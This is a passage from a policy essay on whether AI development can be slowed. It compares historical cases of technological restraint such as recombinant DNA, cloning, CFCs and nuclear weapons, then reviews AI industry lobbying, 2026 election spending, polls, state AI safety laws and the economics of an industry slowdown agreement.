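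Max Tegmark, who organised the 2023 letter, thinks the companies helped create the race that they now say leaves them no choice. In his view, they spent years stalling regulation, and the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic's lobbying for state laws is a partial exception. A worried company can support a law that binds everyone at little risk to its own lead, because doing so does not require it to slow down before its rivals do.

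## Valuable technologies that were slowed or given up

AI companies' voluntary slowdowns have lasted days or weeks. Pause advocates say that people have held back other technologies for decades, including some worth a lot of money. If they are right, premise 3 is wrong to assume that large profits alone show the AI industry can outlast any limit.

Grace argues that the world "barely pursues any technologies", since most possible machines are useless and nobody builds them. She says people would likewise have no economic reason to build an AI that would very probably kill its makers, though they might build one by mistake. She adds that worries about safety or ethics have slowed valuable technologies too, such as fracking, new recreational drugs and a good deal of medicine. For example, from the 1970s to the 2000s the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against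 strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year.

She also thinks economic forces are weaker than people assume, since valuable work often goes undone even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug, penicillin, until 1939, even though about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illness in 1930 alone. This example is of limited help in predicting the course of AI, which has already attracted enormous effort.

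### Scientists who stopped their own experiments

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Paul Berg's at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, warned that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and she dropped the experiment. But researchers kept improving the technique for joining genes from different species, known as recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, one involving genes for antibiotic resistance and the other genes from animal viruses. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

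The halt to some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and most agreed to resume under strict rules, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976. Riskier experiments needed stronger containment, up to laboratories with airlocks and showers. Some also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress never made these rules law, but the NIH funded most of the research and could withdraw its funding.

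People could already see that the technique might make money. A few weeks before the letter, the New York Times described bacteria that might one day produce insulin, and Stanford applied for a patent during the moratorium. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how competition then strained the rules. In early 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the results, and it came to light only when their university looked into rumours. The rules were aimed at natural DNA, so Genentech, founded in 1976, legally avoided them by building its insulin gene from scratch. The NIH began relaxing the rules in late 1978.

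Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, attributes Asilomar's success partly to timing, since scientists settled the matter before entrenched opposition had formed. He doubts the same approach would work where economic self-interest is strong. In Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Grace similarly says it is probably easier to slow a technology before particular people stand to gain "piles of money" from it. AI passed that point some time ago, and frontier developers raise their money privately, so no single funder can make them follow its rules as the NIH could.

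The fears of 1974 turned out to be exaggerated. Berg says that researchers have since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health. An accelerationist could therefore call the moratorium a waste, but it delayed the research by only a few months, and Berg believes it won the public's trust and helped scientists avoid restrictive laws.

### The human clones that never came

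In 1996 researchers in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, and President Clinton soon stopped federal funding for research on human cloning. Many people thought this was futile, and Karpf collects their predictions in *The myth of technological inevitability*. The physicist Richard Seed, who had announced that he would clone a person, wrote in 1998, "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." In February 2001 WIRED predicted on its cover that there would be a human clone within twelve months. A biotech executive told the magazine that somebody had probably made one already, because it was "too bloody easy". Twenty-five years later, nobody has produced a confirmed human clone.

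Seed's argument is the same as premise 2's claim about replacement, and it failed, possibly because cloning a person was harder than he thought. Dolly took 277 attempts, and Karpf argues that a secret university team would have had to falsify its records and stake every member's career on success. But Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so biological difficulty alone probably doesn't explain why nobody has cloned a person.

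Formal bans don't fully explain the restraint either. Many countries banned human cloning, but the United States never passed a federal ban. Grace notes that, without any explicit agreement, countries held back from cloning and genetically altering people, although these techniques might have made them more competitive. It is also hard for anyone who wants fame or customers to hide the birth of a cloned or genetically altered baby. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had edited the genes of twin babies, and a court later sent him to prison.

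But cloning never promised much money, since only a few rich people wanted clones of themselves or of dead children. Barnett and colleagues accept that cloning seems to be a genuine counterexample to their view, but reply that it would take many decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a competitive advantage. This is a good reply, because an employer who cloned a brilliant engineer today would have to wait until the late 2040s for the clone to start work, while a developer can sell a new AI model as soon as it is ready.

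### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Nuclear power offered more money, and sooner. Korzekwa (2023) reports in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that limits on it have sometimes cost countries tens of billions of dollars and caused thousands of deaths a year. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the resistance to 1964, when opponents stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants. The United States never banned nuclear power, but safety oversight made plants about ten times as expensive to build.

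These limits also kept nuclear power from getting cheaper. The cost of a technology usually falls by a constant fraction each time the total amount built doubles. If the fraction is 20%, five doublings cut the cost by about two-thirds (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Nuclear power followed this pattern until about 1970. Regulation and protest then led companies to build fewer plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply and safely. A limit on selling AI might similarly slow its development, because sales pay for research and customers reveal what needs improving. But Korzekwa is unsure how far this applies, since a developer might be able to build a dangerous system while selling very little.

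Voters could reject nuclear power because coal and gas would still supply electricity. Barnett and colleagues think it is easy to restrain a technology that has such substitutes, and Europe's treatment of genetic engineering supports them. Europe can feed itself with ordinary crops. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and since 2015 its members have been free to ban even the crops it approves, which most have done. Enforcement is easier because a few large companies sell most of the seed and inspectors can identify a forbidden crop with a DNA test. Yet Berg points out that countries which refuse genetically modified food still allow medicines made with the same techniques. Those medicines could not be replaced as easily as the crops.

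Restraint on a technology can also weaken when someone badly wants what it produces. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for its data centres from a reactor at Three Mile Island, the site of America's worst nuclear accident. The deal was meant to let the reactor's owner afford to restart it.

### The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once used worldwide as refrigerants and aerosol propellants. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The industry, led by DuPont, resisted regulation for years. The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which first limited production and later ended nearly all of it. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, which has been in force for more than 35 years.

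Several conditions made CFCs easier to phase out. A few large chemical companies made most of the world's supply, and DuPont began to support international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes at higher prices. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out and helped poorer members pay for the change. Monitoring stations could also detect violations by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted.

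Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?* observes that CFCs harm the whole planet, which makes them harder to deal with than asbestos or leaded petrol, whose harm is local. The success of the CFC treaty is therefore encouraging for AI, since the worst AI disasters would also cross borders. It also shows that an industry may stop resisting a limit once its largest producer can profit from it. Sacks suspects Anthropic of hoping to profit from limits on AI in this way. But refrigerators could work with a different coolant, whereas a developer that gives up its next model has no substitute to sell that would do the same work.

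### Experiments to cool the planet

Geoengineering could make money for countries, though probably not for many companies. The best-known plan is to spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight and cool the Earth. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country's share of that benefit would be at least tens of billions of dollars a year, so on these figures it could gain more than it spent even if it acted alone. No treaty bans the practice outright, but no large country has tried it.

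Most of the resistance to geoengineering has come from climate scientists and environmental groups. Korzekwa reports that the subject was taboo among researchers until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, published a paper on it. Within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold, but outdoor experiments remained rare. In 2021 a Harvard team put off a balloon flight in Sweden after environmental groups and representatives of the indigenous Sámi objected. Opponents say that geoengineering hasn't been shown to be safe, though showing this would require experiments. Resistance to such experiments may now be weakening, since a British government agency agreed in 2025 to fund small outdoor tests.

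A small scientific community can apparently hold back a technology for decades without any law, at least while the technology depends on that community's approval and money. The AI field is far too large to do this, and many of its researchers' careers already depend on the technology. The strongest pressure to use geoengineering may also come later. Korzekwa isn't surprised that nobody has used it yet, because the damage from global warming is not yet very high, but he thinks this doesn't explain why there has been so little research.

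### Where profit or rivalry won

Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous climate change, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. Thousands of companies in most of the world's countries produce these fuels, and for most of that time no other energy source was as cheap. Anyone could see that countries were burning more coal and oil than they had promised, but they faced little penalty for it.

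Drago takes hope from renewable power, which governments subsidised before it was competitive and which can now compete with fossil fuels on price. He thinks AI that helps people do their jobs could likewise become an alternative to AI that replaces them. Subsidising an alternative may be a good way to steer AI, but in energy it took decades, and emissions grew in the meantime.

Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the true test of whether people can control technology, because nothing else offers comparable power. Physicists tried to keep the necessary knowledge from Germany. Grace recounts that Leo Szilárd and others sent papers to journals to prove they had made a discovery first, but asked the editors to delay publication. These efforts did not stop the United States from building a bomb, and fear of a German one was a large part of its motive. The Soviet Union followed in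 1949, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons.

Rivalry defeated the attempt to prevent the first nuclear bombs, but later efforts to limit their spread were fairly successful. Most of the thirty or more countries that began or considered nuclear weapons programmes gave them up. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that between 15 and 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. International inspections, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, and American protection of allies all helped to prevent this.

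This kind of success might not be enough for AI. Korzekwa points out that the danger from most past technologies grew with the amount people built, so two nuclear power plants are about twice as worrying as one. But a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case limiting the number of builders to nine would not make anyone safe.

### How AI compares

The table sets AGI beside the eight earlier cases.

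| Technology | Gain expected | Producers | Are breaches easy to see? | Substitute | Who imposed the limit | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Small at first, perhaps a new drug industry | A few laboratories | No | Synthetic genes, from 1977 | Scientists, then the NIH | Seven-month halt, then about two years of strict rules |
| Human cloning | Small | A few teams | Yes, once a child is born | Other fertility treatment | Governments, funders and universities | Since 1997 |
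| Nuclear power | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Few builders | Yes | Coal and gas | Voters and regulators | Decades in some countries |
| Modified crops in Europe | Billions of dollars a year | A few seed companies | Yes | Ordinary crops | The EU and its members | Since 1998, with some approvals |
| CFCs | Billions of dollars a year | A few large companies | Yes, but slowly | Other chemicals | Governments, by treaty | Since 1989 |
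| Geoengineering | Trillions of dollars a year, mostly public | A few research groups | Yes, if large | Cutting emissions | Scientists and campaigners | Decades, now weakening |
| Fossil fuels | Trillions of dollars a year | Thousands of companies | Yes | None as cheap until recently | Governments, weakly | No lasting global limit |
| Nuclear weapons | Military power | Nine countries | Tests yes, workshops no | None | Governments, by treaty | Partly, since 1970 |
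| AGI | Trillions of dollars a year, and military power | A handful of developers | Data centres yes, their use no | Present AI models, in part | Nobody yet | |

Few companies are developing AGI, just as few made CFCs, but the money at stake is closer to that in fossil fuels, and governments compete over AGI as they did over nuclear weapons. Breaches of an agreement to slow AGI would also be harder to detect than breaches of limits on nuclear power. Korzekwa notes that people would soon notice someone building a nuclear plant, but might not be able to tell whether a data centre was training an AI or updating a search engine.

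AI also pays off sooner than nuclear power. In the discussion of *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a reader estimates that a developer can train and release a system within a year and probably break even a few years later. Politicians who want to restrict AI therefore have to confront companies that are already making money, whereas opponents of cloning never faced such an industry.

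### Whether anyone has given up this much

Barnett and colleagues conclude that people cannot prevent a technology that offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Drago objects that nobody could refute this claim, because its defenders can say that any technology people gave up must not have offered decisive advantages. A sceptic can answer him by specifying in advance when restraint fails, for example when a technology offers very large private profits within a few years and has no good substitute. None of the six restrained technologies meets all of these conditions.

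Some of these technologies offered the public large, quick gains. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine faster. Korzekwa thinks such trials might have brought Covid vaccines into use more than a month earlier, and AI Impacts estimates that doing without them led to the loss of $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. Governments, companies and the public all wanted a vaccine quickly, but nobody tested a Covid vaccine this way until regulators had approved several by the usual methods. Korzekwa suggests that regulators are cautious because they take the blame when they approve something harmful but rarely when they block something useful.

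This is a serious problem for the view that quick, overwhelming advantages always win. But the companies may have had little to gain, because they could expect to sell about as many doses a month or two later. Korzekwa considers this kind of uncertainty about who gains the biggest reason to doubt that his cases show strong resistance to temptation. Society may have forgone a trillion dollars while the decision-makers gave up closer to $10 billion. There is much less doubt about who gains from AI, since Anthropic alone is earning about $68 billion a year. The sceptic therefore seems right that nobody has yet held back a technology that offered private companies so much money so soon.

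That makes AI a harder case than any of the six. But AI is easier to control than fossil fuels in one respect, because the most advanced AI chips come from very few suppliers, which governments can regulate, while coal lies under dozens of countries.

### How often restraint succeeds

Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has collected about 160 possible cases of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned, though many still need proper study. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on his research, stresses that many people at the time thought some of these technologies were inevitable. But because Maas looked for cases of restraint, his list cannot show how often restraint succeeds. The same 160 successes would mean a success rate of 80% if people had seriously considered restraining 200 technologies, but only 1% if they had considered 16,000.

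The list could be too short, because people rarely think about technologies that never appeared. A host of Hear This Idea compared this to a bookshelf, where a new book is easier to notice than a missing one. The list could also be too long, because some technologies on it may have failed for technical reasons. Electric cars lost to petrol cars early in the twentieth century, but poor batteries may have had more to do with it than anyone's choice. Human cloning may also have failed partly because it was difficult.

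The treaty on CFCs is enough to refute the claim that commercial interests always prevail, but it doesn't show how often restraint works. To estimate that, a historian could list the technologies that experts in 1970, for example, considered both lucrative and dangerous, without first checking what became of them, and then count how many were slowed or given up. Even then, few technologies on the list would have been expected to make as much money as AI.

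## Lobbying money against public opinion

Voters helped stop nuclear power in Italy, and many Americans seem to want something similar for AI. About two-thirds of Americans think it is developing too fast. Premise 3 is that the interests in favour of speed can defeat or outlast any attempt at restraint. In a democracy, those interests would do this largely with money, and the AI industry spent far more on American politics in 2026 than in any earlier election.

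### Why small groups often beat large ones

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) how an industry can defeat a much larger public. A law that protects everyone also protects people who did nothing to get it passed, so each person does best by leaving the work to others, which economists call free riding. If most people do this, the campaign never starts. A small group has less trouble organizing, because one member may gain so much that it will pay for the whole campaign itself.

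Someone who cares only about their own gain contributes if *v* × Δ*p* is greater than *c*, where *v* is what winning is worth to them, Δ*p* is how much their contribution raises the chance of winning, and *c* is what they pay. Suppose a law to slow AI would cost each of five developers $50 billion and would be worth $2,000 to each of 260 million American adults. The public has more at stake, $520 billion against $250 billion. But a developer gains by spending $100 million on lobbying if this raises the chance of defeating the law by more than 0.2 percentage points. A citizen who gives $20 to the other side gains only if the donation raises the law's chances by more than one percentage point, which no $20 donation does.

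Olson's usual examples were laws that cost each citizen a few dollars, such as tariffs, whereas people might lose their jobs or their lives because of AI. Someone who values their life at $10 million should value a one-percentage-point cut in their risk of death at $100,000, fifty times the figure in the example. They would still be tempted to free ride, because their $20 would be worth spending only if it raised the law's chance of passing by at least 0.02 percentage points.

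Large groups do sometimes win. Trade unions and professional associations attract members by offering them something that outsiders don't get, such as insurance. Some actions, like marking one more box on a ballot, take so little effort that people do them without calculating whether they're worth it. A rich company may also pay for a campaign that benefits the public, which puts small groups with a great deal at stake on both sides. This has happened in AI, where Anthropic has paid for part of the campaign for stricter rules. Olson's theory doesn't predict who wins such a fight.

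### Lobbyists in Washington

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), though such companies also lobby on issues other than AI. Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted 111 lobbyists working for Google's parent company and 86 for Meta.

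Companies that depend more heavily on AI spend less on lobbying, but their spending is growing quickly. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. They have at least 99 AI-related bills in Congress to lobby on.

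Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that wants safer AI, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic outspent OpenAI in the second quarter, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls and AI safety standards among the subjects Anthropic's lobbyists raised. Nvidia opposes export controls, so two of the three companies in the total were partly spending against each other. Adding up an industry's lobbying spending therefore overstates its power when its members want different laws.

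### The election committees of 2026

A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) cites a count that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress in the 2026 elections. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) found that AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not have to name their donors. Much of that money was therefore unspent or went to something other than these races.

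Most of the money passed through two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Sataua reports another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit, on condition that none of the money be spent on elections.

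The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, in which parties choose their candidates. Sledge found that $21.3 million of this concerned Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had co-written the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. The table shows what happened to Bores and other candidates in close contests, using figures from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

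| Contest | Leading the Future and allies | Public First and allies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Graham | | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Flint | | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Buckhout | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
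| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Moskowitz | $857,000 for Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th | | $600,000 against Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd | | $960,000 for Marques | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | | $274,000 for Ricketts | Ricketts won |

Neither network did well, but these results are weak evidence about AI. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and most of the Republicans either network had backed in close races lost. A candidate's party probably mattered far more than who paid for the advertisements.

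A high overall success rate would not have been strong evidence of influence either. The cryptocurrency industry's main network, whose methods the AI donors copied, boasted of backing the winner in about 92% of its races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the network won all 74 contests in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. If it had influenced nobody and picked sides in the competitive races by tossing a coin, it would still have backed the winner about 90% of the time on average.

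Curi (2026) points out in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the advertisements mostly avoided the subject of AI. This makes sense for Leading the Future, since most voters disagree with it. But Public First, which has the more popular position, avoided the subject too, so its strategists may have thought that voters cared more about other things.

Leading the Future spent $8.1 million to stop Bores, an advocate of AI safety. His defeat looks like the industry's best result, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The money may still have served its purpose if it frightened other legislators, which is how such committees get much of their influence. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim as blocking state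 rules and punishing lawmakers who push them. A legislator with no strong views on AI might well decide that a bill isn't worth the risk.

But the threat has weakened. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million, enough for only two more campaigns on the scale of the one against Bores, in a Congress with 535 voting members. Its donors could easily provide more, but they might not want to, since Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews even used the nickname "Data Center Darline" to attack her opponent over the money.

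### What Americans tell pollsters

In a poll published in October 2026 by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, add that about half consider promoting innovation highly important and slightly fewer say the same about competing with China. About eight in ten want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

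The view that AI is advancing too quickly does not depend much on how pollsters ask. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% said "too quickly" in a February survey that also recorded people who were not sure, who made up 16%. Majorities in both parties share this view. YouGov (2026) found around the end of May that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents held it.

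Wording matters much more when the question is about human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) compares several polls, including one from September in which Quinnipiac University found 73% of Americans somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When YouGov asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" *will* end the human race, without naming AI, 41% were. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was *likely* to cause human extinction. A person can be among the 73% but not the 27% without contradiction, since it is reasonable to worry about something that probably won't happen.

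Jain also asked voters for their two most important issues, and only 6% named AI. Of all voters, 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI, and about 2% thought it likely and did, so roughly one in fourteen of those who expect extinction named AI. People who expect AI to kill everyone seem hardly more likely than others to vote on it. Some may think voting cannot help. In a Fox News poll, 63% of voters had little confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly.

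Jain's poll ended in early June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, and AI may have become a more important issue since then. Abdul El-Sayed, who wants a ban on superintelligence, called AI the most important issue of the election and won a Senate seat in Michigan. But he tied AI to jobs and the cost of living, which voters already cared about.

Americans are also more worried about AI than people in many other countries. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. People can be excited about AI without wanting it to develop faster. Still, this pattern helps efforts to slow development because the most advanced developers are in the United States, where voters want them to slow down. But if Asian governments feel less pressure from their own voters,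 they have less reason to join an agreement.

### What three states passed and what they left out

Laws are a better test of premise 3 than elections, because they show what the industry's opponents got. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and Anthropic supported all three.

California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Before training one of the most expensive models, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

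Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, followed it with SB 53 in 2025. Technology trade groups opposed the bill, and OpenAI asked Newsom to exempt companies that followed comparable federal or European rules. Wiener dropped a requirement for independent audits before the bill passed, and Newsom signed it. The law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who report dangers.

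New York's RAISE Act was weakened more before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to remove the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The final law resembles California's but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue when it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

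Illinois adopted an audit requirement that California had dropped. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). So an industry can remove a requirement in one state and face it again in another a year later, which makes restraint harder to "outlast" than premise 3 assumes.

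None of these laws limits the speed of development, and their penalties are far too small to influence a company of Anthropic's size. Legislators twice passed a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and each time a governor kept it from becoming law. This is fairly good evidence for the weaker version of premise 3, that the industry usually wins when a rule could delay a product. It does not prove that the industry always will, because the two governors made their decisions before the Hugging Face attack.

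The conservative columnist Timothy Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that big business doesn't need to capture AI regulation because it is "the father of the regulations". That fits Anthropic's support for the state laws, which mostly require what it already does. But it doesn't explain why Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against the co-author of a law, which it would be unlikely to do if its donors secretly wanted that law.

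### The attempts to override the states

Pre-emption means a federal law replaces state laws on the same subject. Opponents of state regulation have wanted it since at least 2025, because a single weak national law would save them from having to fight bills in fifty states.

Efforts to override state AI laws have failed so far. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of these laws in a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried to add pre-emption of state laws to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws he considered burdensome. However, a president cannot repeal a state law. By November 2026 New York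 had opened registration for the developers its law covers, and Leading the Future was still asking for a national rulebook.

A rich industry with a sympathetic president and a Republican Congress could not get pre-emption, one of the things it wanted most. Olson's theory alone would not have predicted this. Part of the explanation is that pre-emption needs Congress to act, while opponents who only want to keep existing laws can win by preventing a vote. State officials from both parties also had a strong interest in keeping their powers, so the companies faced a small group that, like them, had a lot at stake.

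The difficulty of passing any law also works against a slowdown. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto its bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. If neither side can pass a law, states keep their disclosure rules and developers keep working at whatever speed they choose. But the 99 to 1 vote shows that a majority large enough to override a veto is possible on AI, at least when the question is whether to let states regulate it.

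### Whether elite opinion matters more than polls

Some people who worry about AI have long argued that public opinion will have little effect on policy. Many voters also worry about climate change and nuclear war, yet countries still burn fossil fuels and keep nuclear arsenals. On this view, governments act when scientists, officials and advisers take a danger seriously, so campaigners should focus on producing evidence that convinces experts.

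*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, compared 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States with the preferences of different groups. When about a fifth of affluent Americans favoured a change, the government adopted it about 18% of the time, and when four-fifths did, about 45%. The preferences of average citizens made almost no difference once the researchers controlled for those of the affluent and organised interest groups. Critics reply that the affluent and the middle class agreed on about nine proposals in ten, and that when they disagreed the affluent won only slightly more than half the time. Average citizens may therefore get what they want quite often, even if their preferences don't cause the outcome.

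The events of 2026 fit the argument about elites fairly well. Public opinion on the speed of AI barely moved: 63% said "too quickly" in Pew's February survey, and 64% said "too fast" in the poll published in October. In between, the Trump administration began restricting the most capable models, more than a thousand AI employees asked for the means to slow down, and the heads of the largest developers agreed with them. Since public opinion was nearly constant, something else must have caused these shifts. The employees and executives cited what their own models were doing.

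Elite opinion also helps explain why so little followed. The people who run AI companies had changed their views, but the president, his Treasury secretary and the head of Nvidia had not, and the result was a voluntary accord. If the elite argument is right, convincing a few more of these people would do more for a slowdown than raising public support from 64% to 75%. Voters might still influence them indirectly, because an official who already worries about AI risks less by acting on that worry when most of the public agrees.

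Data centres are the clearest exception. On election day voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, Stan reports, although the Trump administration and much of the industry wanted them built. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Olson's theory explains this result better than it explains the national debate. People near a proposed data centre are a fairly small group, each stands to lose something definite, such as quiet or cheap electricity, and voting against it takes almost no effort.

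These votes also affect speed more directly than any of the three state laws, because developers need somewhere to put their chips. A company that one town rejects can build in another, so each vote probably delays one site by months and AI as a whole by little. The effect would grow if refusals spread faster than companies could find willing towns. But most of these voters were presumably thinking about their electricity bills and water, and a company that paid for both might win them over without slowing down.

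## Agreements between companies, and antitrust law

Developers could agree among themselves to slow down, without waiting for legislation. They might even make more money, because much of what they spend on training goes into overtaking one another, and if they all spent less, none would fall behind. Premise 2 omits this possibility because it assumes that companies' commercial interests all favour speed.

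### Why slowing together could pay

Suppose five equally able developers compete for a market worth $500 billion, and each expects a share of that market equal to its share of their total spending on training. Each extra dollar a developer spends wins it less than the one before, so the five stop raising their budgets when each is spending $80 billion. Each then expects $100 billion of the market and a profit of $20 billion.

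If all five halved their training budgets to $40 billion, they would still split the market equally, and each would triple its profit to $60 billion. But each would be tempted to cheat, because a developer that spent $123 billion while the others kept to $40 billion would win about 43% of the market and make a profit of $94 billion.

A slower pace also lets developers sell each model for longer. If a model costs $10 billion to train and brings in $3 billion a month until a better one replaces it, the profit is $2 billion if it lasts four months and $14 billion if it lasts eight.

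The real gains would probably be smaller. The example assumes that the market is worth the same however slowly AI improves, but customers might well pay less for less capable models. Anthropic has committed to almost $900 billion of purchases and leases, so it could not quickly halve its costs. Developers that stopped competing on capability might also compete harder on price, which would pass some of the savings to their customers.

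Chip makers would lose most directly. In the example, the five developers' training budgets fall from $400 billion to $200 billion, and much of the difference would have gone to Nvidia and its competitors. Customers would wait longer for better models. They would benefit if the slower pace made AI safer, but so would people who are not customers.

An agreement could hurt or help challengers such as Meta and xAI, depending on its terms. If every company had to improve at the same rate, a challenger could never catch up. A common ceiling on capability would help challengers, because the leaders would have to wait at the ceiling until the challengers caught up.

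So companies can have a commercial interest in slowing, provided that they all slow. The potential profit makes such an agreement easier to reach but also harder to trust, because companies could use safety as an excuse to compete less.

### When rivals may agree to hold back

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law since 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals automatically, such as those to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by the more lenient "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The rule of reason would probably apply to an agreement between AI companies to use a common safety test, but an agreement simply to release fewer models looks much more like a limit on output.

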